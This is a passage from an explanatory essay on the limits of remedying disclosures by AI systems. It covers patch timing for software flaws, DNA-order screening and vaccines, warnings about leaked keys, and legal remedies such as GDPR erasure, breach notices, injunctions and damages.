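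Maintainers cannot repair a software flaw they have not heard about, and users need to know that a patch is urgent. But attackers also learn where to look from the announcement and from the patch itself, since anyone can compare the new version of a program with the old one. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and build attacks from them. Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025.

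The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have decided that openness mostly helps defenders when a flaw is minor. Since October 26, 2026, they have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where more people can help assess and repair them. They still take reports of serious flaws in private.

Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 on November 13 and attributes most of the surge to AI (KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Attackers are known to have exploited about 1.4% of them. This supports the case for adaptation, since most published flaws apparently never hurt anyone. But that share has stayed the same while the total has more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has grown too. Some attacks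 also go unnoticed.

The time available for patching is shrinking. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a much shorter time, using a figure from the security firm Rapid7. The two firms must be counting different things, because half of VulnCheck's cases took longer than 80 days.

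Patching is slow. The ratings agency Moody's found that flaws known to be under attack took a median of 87 days to patch, and other flaws 107 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data dates from February 2026, so the times may have changed.

A median of 87 days leaves a lot of systems open in the first week. Suppose that users patch at a steady rate, so that half of the remaining systems are safe after every 87 days. The share still open after t days is then

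0.5^(t/87).

That is about 95% after a week, 79% after a month and 5% after a year. Real users probably patch faster at first and then slow down, so the actual share would be lower after the first week but higher later on.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, shows how far repair can fall behind discovery. The project uses the company's models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws found in open-source programs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the November 2 ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the reported flaws had been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000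 findings to its total in the previous two months, but only 15 fixes.

Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number on its own dashboard, where 629 of 5,087 reported flaws (about 12%) have a patch. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to what each side counts. Anthropic includes every patch that maintainers released after receiving a report, even if they never replied, while VulnCheck includes only flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and has some interest in a harsh verdict, and Anthropic has some interest in a favorable one.

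Neither count means that thousands of serious flaws remain unpatched. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, and when curl's maintainers examined 34 reports from the company, they found that 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. Sorting real flaws from false alarms takes time from the people who write the patches. Anthropic is also short of reviewers. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the company's 29,000 candidate flaws by October.

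Attackers have exploited few of these flaws so far. VulnCheck knows of two that have been exploited among the 442 whose discovery it credits to Anthropic. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes VulnCheck's view that AI currently helps more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. But a patch protects only those who install it, and Anthropic warns that its count of released patches does not show how many people have installed them.

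A patch also does not remove an intruder who is already inside, just as cancelling a stolen key does not delete an account the thief has created. For the most dangerous flaws, the US cybersecurity agency CISA requires federal agencies to patch within three days and to check whether someone has already broken in.

### Barriers to using biological knowledge

Governments and companies can make leaked instructions for a virus harder to carry out and limit how many people fall ill if someone succeeds, but they cannot patch the human body as they would software. The main measures are screening of DNA orders, vaccines and disease surveillance.

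Someone who has the instructions for a virus but not the virus itself may need to buy DNA. Many companies that make DNA compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If an order looks dangerous, they can refuse it, however much help the customer got from a chatbot.

The biggest gap is that many countries do not require screening. Suppose, for illustration, that nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders, that each of the nine catches 95% of dangerous ones, and that a buyer picks a supplier at random. A dangerous order gets through with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1, or 14.5%. Perfect screening by the nine would reduce this only to 10%, while persuading the tenth supplier to screen as well as the others would reduce it to 5%. The real danger is greater because a determined buyer would look for the supplier that does not screen, so the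 least careful supplier matters most, as in the unilateralist's curse.

Screening also works best against known threats. AI tools can design proteins whose sequences do not closely resemble any on the screening list, and laboratories that own a DNA-making machine may not need to order DNA. A DNA supplier also cannot stop someone who already has a virus, and the bird flu researchers who used Claude probably had one.

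A vaccine can make a virus produced from disclosed information much less deadly, though it does not keep anyone from using the information. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes time, even when scientists move fast. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and mass vaccination in Europe and North America began that December, after more than a million people had died. An existing vaccine may also fail against an altered virus, as one did in the Australian mousepox experiment.

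Surveillance means looking for signs of an outbreak, for example by testing patients, wild animals or sewage. It gives people who are not yet infected more time to respond. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found 20 days sooner will have infected a sixteenth as many people by then. Many regions do little testing, though, and most routine tests look only for diseases that doctors already know. Surveillance also cannot help the first people infected, because it works by detecting their infections.

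These barriers would be worth building even if AI did not exist, since vaccines and surveillance protect against natural diseases too. But a country cannot build them in the days after a leak, so it has to rely mostly on the laboratories, factories and laws it already has.

### Who has to act

A leaked key or password cannot be recalled, but its owner can end the danger by making it useless before a thief uses it. Much of the case for fast fixes therefore still holds for this kind of information. Making a disclosed software flaw useless takes longer and leaves many people exposed in the meantime. The approach offers almost no protection for a disclosed diagnosis or genome.

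Even in the best case, the AI developer usually cannot make a leaked key useless alone, because the key's owner has to cancel it and must first learn that it has leaked. The hosting companies in Dragos's study, for example, could not warn their customers until Dragos had warned the companies. When Lasso Security found working keys in Bing's stored pages, it alerted the affected organizations itself and advised them to replace the keys.

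For people whose information has already leaked, a quick warning can therefore matter more than a quick fix. Suppose a developer patches its chatbot one day after a leak, takes ten more days to work out whose keys were disclosed, and then warns the owners, who take another 20 days to cancel them. The keys work for 31 days. Patching the chatbot within an hour would not shorten that period if the warning still went out on the same date, but identifying the owners in one day instead of ten would shorten it by nine days.

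Good records make such warnings possible. If a host keeps its promise to store no prompts, it cannot look up which keys were in the stolen ones, so it can only advise every customer to replace all their keys. Storing the prompts would make the warning more precise but would give a thief more to steal.

Whether information can be cancelled also depends on choices that institutions made long before the leak. Banks can replace a card number within days because they designed their systems for it. The US government rarely issues anyone a new Social Security number, and changing one causes problems because so many organizations use it to identify people. This is a fair argument for prevention, since a fast response works only where somebody has prepared for it. A hospital can call a patient the same day to say that a chatbot has disclosed their diagnosis, but it can't replace the diagnosis the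 way a bank replaces a card number.

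## What the law can order after a disclosure

If a chatbot discloses a patient's diagnosis, the patient can complain to a regulator or go to court. Either may give orders to the hospital, the chatbot's developer and anyone else it can identify, but neither can enforce an order against someone who has a copy and hasn't been found.

| Remedy | What it reaches | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
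| Erasure | The company's own records, and possibly its AI model | Copies whose holders the company can't name |
| Breach notice | The regulator and the people affected | Every copy |
| Removal from search results | The search engine | The page itself and all copies |
| Injunction (an order not to publish or use something) | People the order names, and others who learn of it | Whatever people already know |
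| Return of privileged documents | The opposing side's lawyers | What those lawyers remember |
| Compensation | The company's money | Every copy |

### Erasure and warnings in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data. Article 17 lists the grounds, such as when the person has withdrawn consent or the company has used the data unlawfully. It also lists exceptions, including for freedom of expression, public health and archives.

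If the company has made the data public, it must also take "reasonable steps" to tell others who process the data that the person wants links and copies erased. What is reasonable depends on the cost and the available technology. The company only has to pass on the request, and each recipient may have its own exception. If the person asks who received the data, the company must tell them, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. The person can then learn of holders they didn't know about, if the company kept records.

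The law may not cover someone who holds disclosed data, even if that person's identity is known. Suppose Robb had lived in Dublin when Muse sent his address to the buyer. He could have asked Meta to erase the address, but the GDPR does not apply to someone who keeps an address for purely personal reasons, and it does not prohibit remembering one.

Search engines have their own duties. In 2014, in a case against Google Spain, the EU's highest court ruled that people can ask a search engine to drop certain results from searches for their name. The page behind a dropped result stays online, just as copies of the shared ChatGPT chats stayed online after Google stopped listing them.

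A breach notice can't recover disclosed data, but it can give people time to protect themselves. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, a company must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 requires the company to tell the people affected "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high, as ISW Legal's *Communication of a breach to the data subject* explains. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the company can make a public announcement instead, according to Eduverse's *Security of processing and breach notification*.

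The 72 hours run from the company's discovery of the breach. A host that learns in November of a theft in July can meet the deadline and still leave its customers unwarned for four months. These articles also may not cover every disclosure by an AI, because the GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security. If Copilot shows an employee a layoff plan that the company left open to all staff, the company has arguably failed to secure it. But there may be no security failure to report when a chatbot recites a phone number it memorized from a public website.

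In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours, according to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* notes that the EU's data protection authorities support both changes. The extra day probably matters little to victims, who have a separate right to a warning. The higher threshold could matter more, because regulators would hear about fewer of the small leaks that may come before a large one.

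### Whether a model contains personal data

If a model has memorized someone's address, the developer can delete the address from the training files and block it in the chatbot's answers. A regulator's power to order changes to the model as well depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection argues that a language model's weights describe patterns in language and hold no information about particular people. The paper uses the name Mia Müller as an example. A model splits the name into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and learns how often such fragments follow one another. "Mü" could also begin *Mühe*, the German word for effort. On this view, Mia Müller could demand the correction or erasure of what a chatbot says about her, but could make no demands about the model.

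The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view five months later. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, by extraction or through ordinary questions, is insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators have to judge this case by case and cannot rely on the developer's word alone.

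The words "every person" make the test strict. If a developer trained a model on pages about 200 million people, and the model would give out the details of only one in ten million, those 20 people would be enough to keep the model from being anonymous.

Hamburg's argument about tokens would also imply that a computer file of an ordinary letter doesn't contain the letter, because the file is also stored as numbers that mean nothing individually. The authority distinguishes models from encrypted text because a key restores encrypted text completely, whereas no key restores a model's training data. That is true of most of the data, but not of the passages a model has memorized. For example, researchers who used the right prompt got GPT-2 to output Peter W.'s fax number.

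The authority's argument about effort is better. EU courts treat information as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The authority says that extraction takes expertise, and that checking the results usually requires the training data, which few outsiders have. This may well hold for a chatbot that limits how many questions people can ask. It is less convincing for a model that anyone can download and question without limit, and the EDPB tells regulators to consider direct access to the model as well as future technology. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position, in which a model's output counts as personal data only if someone is reasonably likely to enter the prompt that produces it in a particular application.

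*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that personal data keeps its legal status after someone has made it public. So even though Peter W.'s details were already on the web, the matter is not settled in the developer's favor.

Within a week of each other in November 2025, two courts reached opposite results on a similar question in copyright law, whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. In a case brought by Getty Images, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. Neither case was about personal data, but the different results fit the EDPB's view that the answer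 depends on what people can extract from a particular model.

If the EDPB is right, a regulator that finds unlawful training can fine the developer and order it to erase part of the training data or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model. The regulator has to weigh the cost of an order against the harm, and it can consider that the developer could retrain. Unlearning often leaves data recoverable, so the orders most likely to work are also the most expensive, and a regulator would struggle to justify them over the disclosure of one phone number.

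The EDPB's view also applies to companies that use somebody else's model. They should check whether its developer trained it lawfully, although *Do LLMs actually store data?*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says such checks would take considerable effort. The developer may have to notify these companies when it erases data. It can notify customers who have a contract, but it does not know who downloaded a free copy.

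The Commission also proposed to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments rejected this on October 21, 2026. They do want to let companies with a "legitimate interest" train AI on personal data without consent, though people could still object. None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, and that negotiations can start only then.

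In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb calls the governments' plan "digital expropriation" and says it contains no real safeguards. The plan could also weaken the right to erasure. People can currently demand erasure if a company used their data unlawfully. If the law permitted a company to train AI on that data, people would have to object to the training instead, and the company could reply that its own interests outweigh theirs.

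### Judging a model by its outputs

In *LLMs Are Not Databases* (2026), the lawyer Kristian Stout argues that the law should look at what a model discloses, and that the dispute over what it contains is a distraction. US privacy law mostly works this way already. For example, the health privacy law HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not a company that trained a general-purpose model on web pages that mention patients. Stout also warns that if courts treat invented facts about people as leaks, developers will suppress useful answers to avoid being sued.

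A practical advantage of looking only at the output is that a court does not need to know whether a phone number came from the model's weights or a web search, which outsiders often cannot tell.

Stout also argues that memorization is rare, since researchers confirmed it in only about 0.1% of their GPT-2 samples. That figure is a minimum, because they checked only the samples that looked most suspicious. Stout adds that people with many mentions online face the most risk, which is probably right on average but does not help someone like Peter W.

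A more serious objection is that people cannot check outputs they never see. If a chatbot gives a woman's address to a stranger in a private conversation, she has no way of knowing. She could question the chatbot herself, but suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the address. She could try 100 times and still have a 90% chance of not seeing it, while strangers who ask 10,000 times would get it about ten times.

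The EDPB suggests that developers let people report memorized data, with instructions for reproducing it, but this helps only those who have already seen the output. An output rule would protect more people if developers also had to test their models for personal data and show regulators the results. The rule would then require much of the same evidence as the EDPB's test.

### A bell that nobody can unring

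Courts in the United States and England have long treated the disclosure of a secret as a harm that money may not repair. This matters most before disclosure, because a judge usually grants an injunction before trial only if money awarded later would not be enough.

In *Maness v. Meyers* (1975), the US Supreme Court overturned a Texas court's contempt ruling against a lawyer who had advised a client not to hand over magazines that might incriminate him. People must normally obey a court order and appeal afterwards, but the justices reasoned that appeal courts "cannot always 'unring the bell'" once information is out. If a disclosure might be wrong and would be irreversible, the court should decide whether it is lawful before it happens.

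After disclosure, the same reasoning works against the person who wants the secret kept. In 1986, English judges temporarily barred two newspapers from reporting the contents of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*. The book then came out in the United States and sold around the world. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to make the ban permanent because it could no longer protect anything. The court could still take away the reward for disclosure, and it made *The Sunday Times* give up its profits from an extract printed just before the American edition appeared.

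A leaked diagnosis or home address differs from a state secret because each new reader can cause fresh distress. In *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016), the UK Supreme Court kept an injunction in place for a married celebrity although an American magazine had named him and anyone could find the story online. Four of the five judges thought that front-page coverage in England would still intrude on him and his children. An injunction can therefore still help after private facts leak, if it keeps them from a much larger audience.

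Courts can also make orders against people whose names they do not know. In 2021, criminals stole patient files from Ireland's health service, and the High Court in Dublin ordered the unidentified thieves not to publish them. The thieves had little reason to obey, but websites that learned of the order had good reason to remove the files. Someone had uploaded some of the stolen files to a service that scans for malicious software, and the court ordered its operator to hand over details of the users involved. Such an order can help identify people if an intermediary keeps records, but it cannot identify someone who saved a file from an anonymous download or photographed a screen.

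### Documents sent to the wrong lawyer

The law comes closest to undoing a disclosure when the recipient is the other side's lawyer. Suppose a law firm's AI assistant emails a confidential strategy memo to the opposing lawyers. The memo is privileged, meaning the other side normally has no right to see it or use it in court.

Under the US federal rules for civil cases, if a sender discloses a privileged memo by mistake and notifies the recipients, they must promptly return, destroy or set aside the memo and every copy. They may not use it until the court has ruled on any dispute, and they must try to retrieve any copies they have passed on. The sender keeps the privilege if it took reasonable care beforehand and acted promptly afterwards.

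Recalling a memo sent to opposing lawyers by mistake works because the sender knows exactly who has it, and because lawyers who ignore the rules can lose the case or their license. The lawyers may still remember what they read. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors* (2007), a lawyer suing the carmaker had obtained the defense's strategy notes, apparently by accident, then shared them with his experts and used them to question the other side's experts. The California Supreme Court upheld an order removing his whole legal team and its experts from the case. Because the court could not make them forget the notes, the order left the case to people who had never read them.

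Most other recipients are harder to replace. If an assistant sends the same memo to a competitor, a court can forbid the competitor to use it, but will find it hard to tell whether the memo influenced the competitor's prices the following year.

### What victims can prove

People whose data has leaked often cannot prove that the leak harmed them. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The US Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could seek damages in federal court. It found that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm because the false label had stayed in the agency's files. By the same reasoning, someone whose address a model has memorized but never disclosed would probably have no claim.

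A disclosure to one unauthorized person may be enough for a lawsuit. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), a federal appeals court in New York let a former employee sue after a hacker accessed files containing her Social Security number. The court compared the exposure to publicizing private facts, which the law already treated as a wrong, and did not require proof that anyone had misused the number. She still had to prove that the company was at fault and how much it owed her. If several companies have leaked the same number, a fraud victim also has to deal with each company blaming the others.

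European courts require less proof but may award very little. In a 2024 ruling on phone numbers collected from Facebook, Germany's highest civil court held that losing control of personal data is itself a form of damage, and suggested about €100 in compensation. At that rate, a leak affecting 600,000 people, as many as Scatter Lab's, could cost €60 million if everyone claimed, while a leak of one person's address would cost €100, even if it helped a stalker find that person.

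### Deterring the next disclosure

Fines and damages protect people mainly by giving companies a reason to prevent the next leak. How well this works depends on what share of leaks regulators discover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company could prevent a leak by spending €2 million to check its permissions, and the fine for the leak would be €20 million. If regulators learn of one such leak in 20, the expected fine is €1 million, so skipping the check is cheaper. If they learn of one in five, the expected fine is €4 million, so the check saves money.

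Breach notices also support deterrence by bringing leaks to regulators' attention. But a company that fears a fine has a reason not to look for leaks, since its duty to report begins only when it becomes aware of one. Requiring companies to keep access records and search them regularly would reduce that incentive. The searches would also identify more of the recipients, whom a court could then order to delete or stop using their copies.
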